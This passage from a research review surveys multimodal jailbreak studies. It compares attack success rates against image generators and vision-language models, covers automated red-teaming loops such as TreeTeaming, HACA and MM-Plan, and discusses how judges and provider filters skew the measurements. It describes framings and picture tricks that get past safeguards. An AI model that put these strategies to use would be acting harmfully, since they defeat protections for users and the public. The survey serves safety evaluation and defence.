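| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 17.4 |

For the two commercial models, spreading the request over four turns raised the success rate only 2.3 points above that of a single edit. Similarly, splitting the same content across messages in a conversation has often been found to make little difference. The three open models were safer with four turns than with a direct request, probably because they were worse at carrying out a series of edits. Lee and colleagues note that a low success rate can reflect a failure to follow instructions.

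Editing systems also respond much more to the instruction than to the picture. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, applied the same nine instructions to 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of edits with a harmful instruction, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini blocked 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as improving the image quality, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of edits, respectively. When the instruction was harmful, the block rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point.

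Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether an editor should refuse to brighten a violent photograph. But both systems also refused about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful by hiding or blurring something in it. The study covers only single edits. Over a series of edits, a system with this weakness might keep editing a picture that earlier steps had already made unsafe, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

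### Series of pictures that are harmful together

Checking each finished picture separately misses harm that comes only from the series as a whole. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents 55 hateful picture stories in which each panel shows an ordinary scene. The researchers wrote each story in two languages and three visual styles, and ran every version three times on five image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Image.

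The generators failed to complete only 2.2% to 6.2% of the stories, because of refusals or technical errors. People judged between 80.4% and 99.0% of the completed stories to be hateful, with the highest rate on GPT Image 2. The two models with the lowest rates scored lower because they garbled Chinese writing, which removed the hateful meaning from some panels, and not because they were safer. Their rates in English were 96.9% and 99.0%.

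Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, was the best existing detector that Leng and colleagues tested. It recognised 67.5% of 969 hateful stories from the finished pictures. When it was instead given the first picture and all the user's instructions so far, it recognised 92.6% and raised no false alarms on 990 harmless stories. The intent is evidently easier to recognise from the instructions than from the pictures. But the researchers wrote the stories in advance, so the result doesn't show how well this kind of monitoring would work against a user who adapts to it.

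### Calibrated tests of newer image generators

It is hard to judge whether a picture is harmful, even without a series of edits, and a poor judge can make a failed attack look successful. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) checked the automated judges used in earlier work against human labels for about 1,300 generated pictures. NudeNet, a common nudity detector, found only 8% of the violations that people had confirmed in pictures from DALL·E 3. Another judge, InternVL2, found 79% of them, but only 35% of the pictures it flagged were real violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given strict written criteria, found 70%, and 67% of its flags were correct.

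The measured success of RPG-RT, an earlier attack method, depended heavily on the judge. In one run on DALL·E 3, 17 of 33 prompts counted as successes when NudeNet was the judge. In the same run, the calibrated judge found only three violating pictures in 990 attempts.

RISE searches for general attack strategies instead of rewriting one prompt at a time. Researchers also use this approach against vision-language models. An attacker model turns each strategy into many prompts, and the calibrated judge's scores guide the search. The researchers then tested the five best strategies, generating three pictures per prompt and counting a success if any of them broke the rules. The table gives success rates in per cent. People confirmed the successes for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures are estimates that correct the judge's count for its false-alarm rate.

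| Type of content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hate | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

The two newer models, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, resisted requests for nudity better than DALL·E 3, which dates from 2023. They did worse on self-injury and graphic violence, although the researchers used a different attacker model for those two categories on DALL·E 3. People also agreed less about what counts as a violation in categories other than nudity, so the rates for those categories are less certain.

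Kharlapenko and colleagues tested only single text prompts. A similar search over series of edits might find failures that fixed tests such as UniSAFE miss, but people would first have to check its judge on whole series as well as on single images.

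## Automated red teaming of multimodal models

A fixed set of tests covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and people can try only a limited number of variations by hand. Automated red teaming gives much of the work of devising and trying attacks to an attacker model. RISE, for example, uses this approach to search for failures in image generators.

### The basic loop

Most systems repeat the same steps:

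1. The tester chooses a risk, such as a rule that the target model might break.
2. An attacker model writes a test.
3. The system sends the test to the target model.
4. A judge scores the reply.
5. The attacker model revises the test or starts a new one, until an attack succeeds or the system reaches its limit on queries.

In the soup example, the tester would give the attacker model the rule against onion soup recipes. If the target refuses the first test, the attacker model receives the refusal and looks for a version of the test that the target might answer. The tester ends up with a record of which tests produced the recipe.

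*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows this loop closely, using a vision-language model as the attacker. In each round, the attacker examines the target's last reply and the last picture, then writes a new message and a description of a new picture, which an image generator draws. The target receives only the newest message and picture, so each attack is a single turn even though the attacker works over several rounds.

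IDEATOR succeeded against MiniGPT-4 on 94% of 100 harmful requests, averaging 5.34 queries per success. MiniGPT-4 was a weak target, since it gave harmful replies to 35% of the requests without any attack. The table shows how the success rate (in per cent) varied with the number of separate starts and the number of rounds after each start.

| Rounds per start | 1 start | 3 starts | 5 starts | 7 starts |
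|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

Revising a test worked about as well as starting a new one. Three rounds from one start succeeded on 68 requests, and three separate starts succeeded on 64. Five starts without revision (five queries) succeeded on 78, and three starts with one revision each (six queries) succeeded on 76. On this target, most of the loop's benefit seems to have come from extra attempts rather than from using the replies to revise the test.

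Wang, Li and colleagues also used the method to build a benchmark of 3,654 attacks. In February 2025, the harder of its two sets succeeded in 46.3% of cases on GPT-4o and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 72.2% on GPT-4o Mini, even though the researchers had selected these attacks because they had worked on that model. A different judge could explain part of the shortfall from 100%, but some attacks succeed once by luck and fail when repeated. A fair success rate therefore requires running the selected attacks again, as with the automated search for video prompts.

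### Coordinating pictures, text and turns

A text-only attacker model has to choose words. Li, Li and Shao (2026) point out in *TreeTeaming* that an attacker model that uses pictures must also divide the request between picture and text, then use image tools to produce a picture that conveys its share of the request. If the picture comes out wrong, the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the target's safety training.

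TreeTeaming has a separate model check whether each test carries out the intended strategy. Adding this check raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 78.8% to 87.6%, and the tests it filtered out had succeeded only 14.6% of the time. However, when a person reviewed 200 tests and found 27 that did not follow their strategy, the checker had passed 15 of them. Any record of which strategies work will therefore list some successes under the wrong strategy.

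The number of possible attacks grows quickly as options and turns are added. Five ways of wording a request and five ways of drawing it give 25 combinations for a single message. If the attacker model has K options at each of N turns, there are Kᴺ possible conversations, so four options over ten turns give 4¹⁰, or about a million. No system can try them all, and the main designs differ in how they narrow the search.

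### Growing a tree or combining elementary strategies

TreeTeaming organises attacks as a tree, with broad ideas as branches and specific strategies as leaves. At each step, a language model either refines a strategy that already works fairly well or adds a new one. A strategy qualifies for refinement if its success rate is above

τ = max{τ₀ × (1 − N/N_max), τ_min}

where N is the number of strategies so far, N_max is the most allowed, τ₀ is the initial threshold and τ_min is the lowest it can go. With an initial threshold of 50% and a limit of 20 strategies, for example, the threshold would be 25% after ten. The search therefore explores widely at first and later settles for improving what it has.

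When Li, Li and Shao replaced the tree with a plain list of strategies, the success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, but only from 96.4% to 94.8% on the easier target Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They attribute the tree's advantage to its branches, which make the language model less likely to propose minor variations on one idea.

TreeTeaming had a higher success rate than every method it was compared with on 11 of 12 models, but its lead on the strongest models was small or absent. MML, the attack that puts distorted or encoded text in pictures, succeeded in 97.8% of cases on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MML succeeded in 60.4% of cases and TreeTeaming in 61.6%. MML failed almost completely on three of the older open models, which could not undo the distortion. An automated search is most useful here because it adapts to each target, including models on which a well-known attack does not work.

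In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present HACA, a system that reuses published attacks instead of looking for new ones. It breaks them into 30 elementary strategies, 15 for text and 15 for pictures. Each set has five strategies that change the layout, five that change the apparent meaning and five that change the encoding. A language model picks one strategy from each of these six groups, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and other models then write the text and draw the picture.

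HACA succeeded in an average of 95.5% of cases across five models. On GPT-5 it succeeded in 97.7%, with an average of 1.90 queries. The paper lists TreeTeaming as a comparison method but leaves it out of the main results, so they don't show which of the two designs works better.

The pictures contributed little to that result. On 50 requests about illegal activities, the text strategies alone succeeded on GPT-5 in 94% of cases and the full combination in 100%, a difference of three requests. The picture strategies alone succeeded in 24%, but in that test the typed message still contained the plain harmful request, which an ordinary text filter could catch. Changing the encoding mattered even less than the pictures. Adding it to the other two kinds of strategy raised the rate only from 98% to 100%. HACA's results on GPT-5 are therefore mainly evidence of a weakness to reworded text.

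### Expanding or planning whole conversations

*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker model a written policy instead of a list of specific requests. The attacker model first looks for promising opening messages, using a record of which earlier ones worked. It then expands each opening into a conversation that can mix text and pictures, and may invent new strategies as it does so.

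FERRET succeeded in 21.7% of three-turn conversations on Llama 4 Maverick, 18.7% on GPT-4o and 15.3% on Claude 3 Haiku. GOAT, which also holds conversations but does not learn better openings, scored 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower. When the researchers limited FERRET to one turn on Maverick, its success rate fell to 13.7%.

FERRET decides each turn after the target's last reply, whereas MM-Plan writes the whole conversation in advance, including the user's role, the message for each turn and any change to the picture, such as cropping. Zhang, Ge and colleagues, who developed MM-Plan, argue that choosing one turn at a time favours messages that bring immediate progress over those that help only later. They also argue that planning takes fewer messages, because trying K complete plans of N turns takes K × N messages, while a full search takes Kᴺ conversations. The real reduction is much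 smaller than that comparison implies, because no practical turn-by-turn attack searches every branch.

The planner is a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which learns by trial and error. It writes several plans for the same case, the system carries them out, and each plan receives a reward

R = V × (s + p − αu − βd)

where V is 1 if the software can read the plan and 0 otherwise, s is the judge's success score, p measures progress over the conversation, u is the share of the allowed turns that the plan uses, and d is 1 if the conversation drifts away from the goal. The constants α and β set the size of the two penalties. Training then compares each plan with the others in its group:

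Âₖ = (Rₖ − mean) / standard deviation

If four plans score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The last plan's normalized score is +1.67 and the first plan's is −1, so training makes plans like the last one more likely.

This method depends on partial credit. Before training, plans succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 9.7% of the time. With a pass/fail reward, all four plans in a group would fail about 66% of the time (0.903⁴), assuming independent attempts. The planner learns nothing from such a group because all four rewards are equal. Training with the pass/fail reward raised the success rate only to 10.3%, while a graded success score raised it to 25.3% and the full reward to 46.3%.

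The researchers tested MM-Plan on 320 cases from VE-Safety, their benchmark of requests that depend on the picture. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target model | Direct request | Best earlier attack | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6 | 3.1 (Crescendo) | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 24.4 (FigStep) | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 | 15.9 (Crescendo) | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 33.8 (Crescendo) | 54.4 |

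Part of MM-Plan's lead comes from training against the target model, which the earlier attacks did not do. A planner trained only against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 29.7% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is 5 points above FigStep, compared with 22 points when the planner was trained on the target. MM-Plan also uses FigStep's method for its final message by default, and without it the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 41.3%.

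Disabling changes to the picture cut the success rate by 27.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.4 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang, Ge and colleagues think these changes help because an image filter may accept each part of a picture it would block as a whole. Pictures mattered far more here than in HACA's test on GPT-5, probably because VE-Safety contains only requests that need the picture.

### Why the success rates differ so much

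| System | Coverage | Reported cost | Examples of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEATOR | 100 requests, then 3,654 benchmark attacks on 11 models | 5.34 queries per success | 94% on MiniGPT-4 |
| TreeTeaming | 500 requests in 10 categories, 12 models | 11.75 hours per target model | 87.6% on GPT-4o |
| HACA | 350 requests in 7 categories, 5 models | 1.90 queries on GPT-5 | 97.7% on GPT-5 |
| FERRET | 3,900 conversations based on a guard model's policies, 3 models | Three turns per conversation | 18.7% on GPT-4o |
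| MM-Plan | 320 requests in 15 categories, 8 models | About $30 to train against a frontier model, then $0.01 per plan | 13.8% on GPT-5 |

HACA had a success rate of 97.7% on the August 2025 release of GPT-5 and MM-Plan had 13.8%, but these rates can't be compared directly. FigStep succeeded on GPT-5 in 5.7% of cases in the HACA paper and 0.6% in the MM-Plan paper, so the requests and the judging (which for MM-Plan required details from the picture) clearly differed.

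FERRET's rates are also low because they cover every conversation it generated, including early and unpromising ones. IDEATOR and HACA instead count a request as a success if any of several attempts works.

### Models that refuse to act as attackers

Strong models should make better attackers, but they often refuse to help with attacks. When Zhang, Ge and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write attack plans, it refused in all 320 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always refused. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off between how capable an attacker model is and how often it complies. For their harder benchmark, they used Gemini with its safety settings turned off.

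Developers can avoid the problem by using a version of their own model without refusal training. Meta's FERRET uses such a "helpful only" model. Outside researchers usually have to rely on smaller open models, so their tests may understate what a more capable attacker could achieve.

Some of MM-Plan's failures came from the planner. It sometimes misidentified an object in the picture and based the whole plan on the mistake. In other cases, it kept the conversation so innocent that the target gave advice on preventing the harm. Both kinds of failure lower the success rate in the same way as resistance by the target.

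### What automated searches miss

An attacker model that finds one successful trick tends to repeat it, a problem known as mode collapse. In FERRET's tests on Llama 4 Maverick, the attacker succeeded 33.0% of the time when shown only its past successes, compared with 21.7% when shown a random mix of successes and failures. Mehrabi and colleagues give no diversity score for the more successful version, so the additional successes could be different attacks or repeats of the same one.

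Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *ARMs* with a memory that stores the best attack for each pair of risk and strategy. The system also ignores its memory at random, often at first and less often later. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, mentions earlier work that instead rewards the attacker model for prompts that differ from previous ones.

Measuring variety is harder than encouraging it. ARMs scores two tests by

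diversity = 1 − cos(a, b)

where a and b are vectors that represent the tests and cos is their cosine similarity. Its tests averaged 0.423, compared with 0.216 for X-Teaming, an earlier text-based system. But two tests with very different pictures can exploit the same weakness, and two similar ones can exploit different weaknesses. In the FERRET paper, the method with the most diverse attacks also had the lowest success rate on all three models. TreeTeaming's measure of strategy diversity uses only text descriptions of the strategies and ignores the pictures. A count of distinct safeguards that failed would be more useful to a developer. *EvoFlint* (2026) makes a related complaint about multi-turn systems for text models, which produce successful attacks but no reusable map of the failures.

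The tests can also be unrealistic. Most of these systems take their requests from fixed lists, and TreeTeaming's list includes legal, financial and health advice, where a reply counted as harmful may be an ordinary answer. ARMs can instead generate requests from written rules, such as the EU AI Act, which broadens coverage but still doesn't show what hostile users ask. One goal in *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, is to respect the limits that real attackers face.

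The judge causes a more basic problem because the search follows its scores. If the judge wrongly counts a type of reply as a successful attack, the attacker model learns to elicit more of it. If the judge can't detect a type of harm, the search moves away from real failures. The inflated success counts that RISE found with a poor judge are an example of the first effect.

FERRET's human checks suggest that one judge can make both mistakes. On Llama 4 Maverick, the automated judge found harmful replies in 13.7% of single-turn tests, but people found them in only 6% of a sample of 250. For three-turn conversations, the judge found 21.7% and people found 27.4% of a sample of 1,000. Mehrabi and colleagues describe these results as consistent with each other. If p is the true success rate, the judge should report

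s × p + f × (1 − p)

where s is the share of real successes that it detects and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. If the samples are representative and the human labels are correct, f must be at least 8% for single-turn tests, and s can be at most 79% for conversations. By the judge's count, conversations succeeded 1.6 times as often as single prompts, but by the human count they succeeded 4.6 times as often. A developer who relied on the judge would badly underestimate the risk from conversations.

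A judge that reads only text also can't check answers against images. For example, it can't verify that directions for a maze match the drawing, so it may count a confident but useless answer as a success.

### Publishing attacks and tools

Automated red teaming produces working attacks, and researchers disagree about how much to publish. The IDEATOR and TreeTeaming teams released their code and data. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues withheld HACA's full code and support graded disclosure, in which the amount of detail depends on who receives it. Zhang, Ge and colleagues chose to release VE-Safety, the evaluation code and the basic planner, but not the trained planner's weights, which they thought could make misuse easier.

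Publication helps others check results and repair models. The TreeTeaming team could not run two earlier red-teaming systems on most of their targets because the code was unavailable. Developers can also train models on the attacks. Chen, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3-38B on examples that paired attacks found by ARMs with reasoned refusals. On requests based on the EU AI Act, ARMs's success rate then fell from 87.7% to 29.2%. The model's scores on general ability tests changed little, but those tests don't measure whether it refuses harmless requests. The training data covered the same law, so protection against unfamiliar risks may be weaker. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the average harm score under ARMs fell only from 98.5% to 69.6%.

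The main risk is that published strategies remain useful after individual prompts stop working. The tests TreeTeaming wrote for DeepSeek-VL, an older open model, succeeded only 18.8% of the time on GPT-4o. When it reused the strategies behind those tests to write new ones for GPT-4o, the success rate was 81.6%. A change based on one discovered strategy also raised FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o from 3.4% to 87.5%. Removing the exact prompts from a paper therefore offers limited protection if the paper still explains the strategies in detail.

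Withholding MM-Plan's weights probably deters casual misuse more than it deters a skilled team, since training cost only about $30 in queries and used eight graphics processors. Success rates, judging rules and evaluation code are very useful to other researchers but of little use to attackers, so there is a strong case for publishing them. Telling affected developers about effective new strategies before publishing the details would give them time to respond.

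## Measuring which part of a combined prompt causes the failure

A developer who knows only that an attack succeeds 40% of the time can't tell what to fix. Suppose a model gives out the forbidden onion soup recipe when a user sets the request in a short story, prints it in an image and adds a picture of a chef's diploma. The story, the printing or the diploma could be responsible, or the model might fail only when all three are combined. Depending on the cause, the developer might need more safety training on reworded requests, on text in images or on pictures that make a request look legitimate.

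Published attacks usually differ in all these respects at once, so comparing their success rates doesn't reveal the cause. Testers have to change one part and keep the others the same. Let S(h, t, v, c) be the success rate for a harmful aim h, wording t, added picture v and carrier c, where the carrier is the form in which the instruction arrives (typed, or printed in an image). The average effect of the diploma is then

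mean over h, t and c of [S(h, t, diploma, c) − S(h, t, no added picture, c)]

The same aims are tested with and without each part, so the difference in results can't come from one side having easier requests. The average can still mislead if the parts interact. If the diploma adds 20 points when the request is written as a story and nothing with nine other wordings, its average effect is only 2 points, even though one combination is dangerous.

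### Crossing wording, pictures and carriers

MMJailBench, published by Wang and colleagues in August 2026, tests every combination of 272 harmful aims, six templates, five kinds of picture and two carriers. The templates frame the request as an academic analysis, a story, a piece of code, a structure to complete, a task for a system role or a safety discussion. The pictures show a danger, a work setting, a person in a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document. The combinations make 16,320 cases (272 × 6 × 5 × 2), which the researchers ran on 16 models.

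Average attack success rates ranged from 2.17% on GPT-5 to 78.38% on GLM-4.6V. These averages depend on the mix of topics. For economic harm, 84.0% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-VL-Plus and 49.7% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. For sexual content, the rates were 24.9% and 34.8%, so a benchmark with enough sexual content would reverse the ranking of these two models.

The wording mattered much more than the kind of picture or the carrier. The table gives each template's success rate in per cent, averaged over all 16 models and for three of them.

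| Framing | Average of 16 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 64.4 | 10.0 | 59.4 | 88.4 |
| Structure to complete | 60.0 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 57.1 |
| Academic analysis | 57.3 | 5.4 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| Code | 37.4 | 2.5 | 21.0 | 37.1 |
| Safety discussion | 31.7 | 3.3 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| System role | 23.0 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 0.1 |

The most effective template differs by model. The template that gives the model a structure to complete was by far the most effective on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but one of the less effective on Kimi K2.5. A benchmark of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have measured a 32% success rate if it had used only this template, and zero if it had used only the system role.

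Each framing has only one template, so the results could reflect the quality of that template rather than the framing itself. None of the six templates is a plain request, so the benchmark compares jailbreak wordings with each other but doesn't measure how much any of them adds over a plain request.

Wang and colleagues compare the four parts by range, the difference between the highest and lowest success rates each produces. By that measure, the harmful aim mattered more than the framing on 14 of the 16 models. But a range tends to grow with the number of options, and there are 272 aims, with 60 replies each, and six framings, with 2,720 replies each. The standard deviation of the average rates is less sensitive to the number of options. It is 15.7 points for framing, 5.1 for the carrier and 0.9 for the five kinds of picture, which supports the conclusion that framing matters most among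 these three.

### What the added pictures contribute

The five kinds of picture differ little from one another, but all are relevant to the request. To measure the effect of relevance, Wang and colleagues also tested blank images, random noise, nature photographs and no added picture.

| Added picture | Success rate | Change from no picture |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | +12.96 points |
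| Identity credential | 45.24% | +10.47 |
| Work setting | 44.87% | +10.10 |
| Professional role | 43.60% | +8.83 |
| Danger | 43.22% | +8.45 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 |
| Noise | 35.53% | +0.76 |
| Nature photograph | 35.49% | +0.72 |
| None | 34.77% | – |

On average, then, a picture's content matters far more than its presence. But a small average effect can hide opposite changes in individual models. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests, blank images made some models refuse more and others refuse less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also departed from the pattern here, as attacks on it succeeded relatively often without a picture.

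Wang and colleagues emphasise documents and credentials, which they think make a request seem legitimate. The evidence that authority has a special effect is weaker than the evidence for relevance in general. In the results for individual models, authorisation documents average 46.7% and pictures of danger 45.3%. These averages differ slightly from those in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. The documents were the most effective of the five kinds on eight models, but the least effective on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash.

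It is also unclear how relevant pictures raise the success rate. They might make refusals less likely, or they might lead a model that would have answered anyway to give more specific instructions, which would raise its harmfulness score. A picture of danger seems more likely to trigger a refusal than to prevent one, so its 8-point effect may come partly from more specific answers. Reporting refusals separately from the quality of the remaining answers would distinguish the two effects.

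Wang and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 12B for an explanation. The difference between the model's internal activity for authorisation documents and for pictures of danger grew in the later layers. At one of these layers, attention to harm-related words was lower when the picture was a document. But any two kinds of picture should produce different internal activity. To show that this difference weakens refusals, the researchers would have to change the activity directly and see whether the refusals returned.

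### Typed and printed instructions

Typed instructions succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than the same instructions printed in an image. The gap ranged from 6 to 12 points across all 18 types of harm, and errors in reading the image text explain little of it.

Three models account for most of the difference between typed and printed text. Typed text had an advantage of 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 on Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 on Gemini 3 Flash, but averaged about 3 points across the other 13 models. The printed version must have worked better on some models, because the average gap ignoring direction was 13.3 points, larger than typed text's net advantage of 10.1. The result applies to plain, legible print, so it doesn't contradict Azulay and colleagues' finding that a code of symbols worked better on Claude Haiku 4.5 in pictures than in text.

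The researchers report the effect of each part separately, so it is unclear whether some combinations have a larger effect than their parts' separate effects added together. One could test this with the full set of replies, for example by checking whether an authorisation document adds more to an academic framing than to a story.

This testing can be done with fewer cases. A sample of 1,500, chosen to keep the same mix of topics, framings, pictures and carriers, gave success rates that differed from the full results by 0.79 points on average and 3.53 at most. Estimates for particular combinations would be less precise, because the sample has only about 25 cases for each combination of framing, kind of picture and carrier.

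### Isolating one property of an image

A type of picture, such as "authorisation document", combines many visual properties. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to identify the individual properties that make image attacks work. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, which comes with its own scoring method, and first measured how often the models answered without any attack. The table gives success rates in per cent. CS-DJ, the attack in the last column, prints parts of a request inside a grid of other pictures.

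| Target model | Typed request alone | With a harmless picture | CS-DJ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7 | 4.8 | 60 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 | 84 |

These controls rule out two explanations for the attack's success: that the models would have answered the requests anyway, and that attaching any picture would have worked. Because CS-DJ replaces the typed request with a neutral instruction as well as adding a picture, the last column measures the effect of the whole attack, not the picture alone.

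To isolate the image's effect, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction identical and changed only what surrounded it. They recorded the number of tiles in the grid, two indicators of visual detail, the source of the pictures, and how closely the image matched the request according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. They attributed a difference in success to one of these properties only if no other recorded property had changed.

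Applying this rule led the researchers to overturn one of their own results. On Gemma-3-4B, the attack's success rate had risen from 2.9% with one tile to 6.1% with four and 45.7% with twelve, which seemed to support the idea that complicated images distract a model from safety. They then found that only the twelve-tile images contained the printed parts of the request. When they built new images that always included those parts and varied the number of different pictures around them, the success rates were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. All the new grids had twelve tiles, so the effect of the number of tiles itself remains untested.

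Such mistakes matter for defence. If visual complexity caused the failures, developers could try to screen out complicated images. Chen and colleagues tested a filter based on each tile's compressed file size and found that catching 80% of the attack tiles would also flag 67% of harmless ones.

Five of the 13 main comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing, but only one met the rule for attributing the effect to a single property. For that comparison, the researchers generated scenes to match each request, then swapped them between requests. This changed how the images related to the requests while keeping their layout, source and visual detail almost the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate fell from 23.2% to 11.3%.

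The swapped scenes often came from a different category of harm, which might have triggered refusals for an unrelated reason. When Chen and colleagues swapped scenes only within categories, the success rate still fell by 8.9 points. But these scenes also depicted something harmful, so the fall could be because a related scene makes the model more likely to answer, or because an unrelated harmful scene makes it more likely to refuse. Testing unrelated harmless scenes from the same image generator would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do so.

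The other four models in the main comparison showed no significant effect from the swap, but the experiment may have missed effects smaller than about 6 to 10 points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with 119 requests from another test set, the rate fell by 6 points, but that test could reliably detect only changes of at least 13 points. The evidence that relatedness matters therefore comes from one model and one set of requests.

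Details that nobody intended to test can have a larger effect than relatedness. On Gemma-3-4B, two ways of fitting unrelated photographs into the same grid produced success rates of 60% and 41%. The more successful version left much more white space around the pictures, but the two versions also resized the pictures differently. Researchers who reimplement an attack from its published description could easily introduce a difference like this.

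Chance can also make a change to the prompt look like a cause. When each request was sent once, shrinking the printed text seemed to raise the attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B by a statistically significant 7 percentage points. With three replies per request, the estimated effect was 1.2 points and no longer significant. Two replies from this model to the same input received different verdicts about 10% to 12% of the time.

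### Requests that never reach the model

A commercial service can block a request before the model replies, so a low success rate may reflect a separate filter. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to resist every attack that surrounded the request with random noise. According to the logs, the provider had returned an error or an empty response for all 313 requests, and the model itself had refused none of them.

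| Surrounding pictures | Blocked by the provider | Success among all requests | Success among requests not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 0% | – |
| Unrelated photographs | 4.2% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Scenes related to the request | 41.5% | 22.0% | 37.7% |
| Scenes made for other requests | 1.0% | 25.9% | 26.1% |

If b is the share of requests that the provider blocks, the two success rates are related by

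success among all requests = (1 − b) × success among requests not blocked

For the related scenes, this gives 0.585 × 37.7%, or 22%. Unrelated photographs appear more dangerous than related scenes if we count all requests, but less dangerous if we count only the unblocked ones.

The rate among all requests is the relevant one for assessing the risk from the whole service, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the same filter. The rate among unblocked requests doesn't reliably measure the model's behaviour either, because the provider may have blocked the most plainly harmful requests, and those that remain may be easier or harder for the model to refuse. Chen and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from these results about what makes an image effective. The logs also don't show why the provider blocked so many of the images.

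Researchers need to record requests blocked by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the filter for better safety training, or an experiment on images could end up measuring which images the filter rejects.

### Judges with different standards

Even when the inputs are carefully controlled, the measured effect depends on the judge. StrongREJECT's scoring method asks a judge model whether the reply refuses the request, then has it rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

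(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

where refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success.

Suppose a model responds to the soup request with a confident description of the cooking process but gives no quantities or times. If the judge rates the reply 2 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, the score is 0.625 and the attack counts as a success. MMJailBench gives high-level or partial information a 3, just below its threshold for success, so the same reply could count there as a failure. The two tests define success differently, so their results can differ even when neither judge makes a mistake.

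One person labelled 250 of the replies in Chen and colleagues' study and agreed with the judge on 80.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.594, where 1 means perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included many borderline replies, so agreement across all replies is probably higher.

The judge's error rate varied between conditions, which usually distorts a comparison more than a uniform error rate would. If human labels replaced the judge's, the estimated success rate would rise by 7.2 points for plain FigStep and fall by 3.4 points for a version with unrelated photographs around the text. On Gemma-3-4B, the photographs appeared to raise the success rate by 35 points, but with these corrections the increase would be about 24 points. This still supports the conclusion that the photographs help the attack, though the estimated effect is about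 a third smaller.

Replacing the judge model can change the results even more. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a smaller, non-OpenAI judge, and the success rates differed by 2 points for plain FigStep and 18 points for the version with photographs. The 18-point difference is larger than the effect of relatedness. On Qwen3-VL-8B, that effect was 11.9 points with GPT-4o-mini and 20.8 with the smaller judge. The direction of the effect was the same with both judges, but its size is very uncertain.

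### Models that judge their own replies

In MMJailBench, GPT-5 was both the main judge and the model with the lowest attack success rate, and a model might be lenient towards replies that resemble its own. Human experts agreed closely with GPT-5's harmfulness scores (a weighted kappa of 0.97), and using their labels changed the success rate by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues don't report agreement separately for GPT-5's own replies, so this check can't rule out leniency towards them. However, GPT-5 would still rank as the safest model unless the judge missed about three-quarters of its harmful replies, since the next-lowest success rate was 8.96%.

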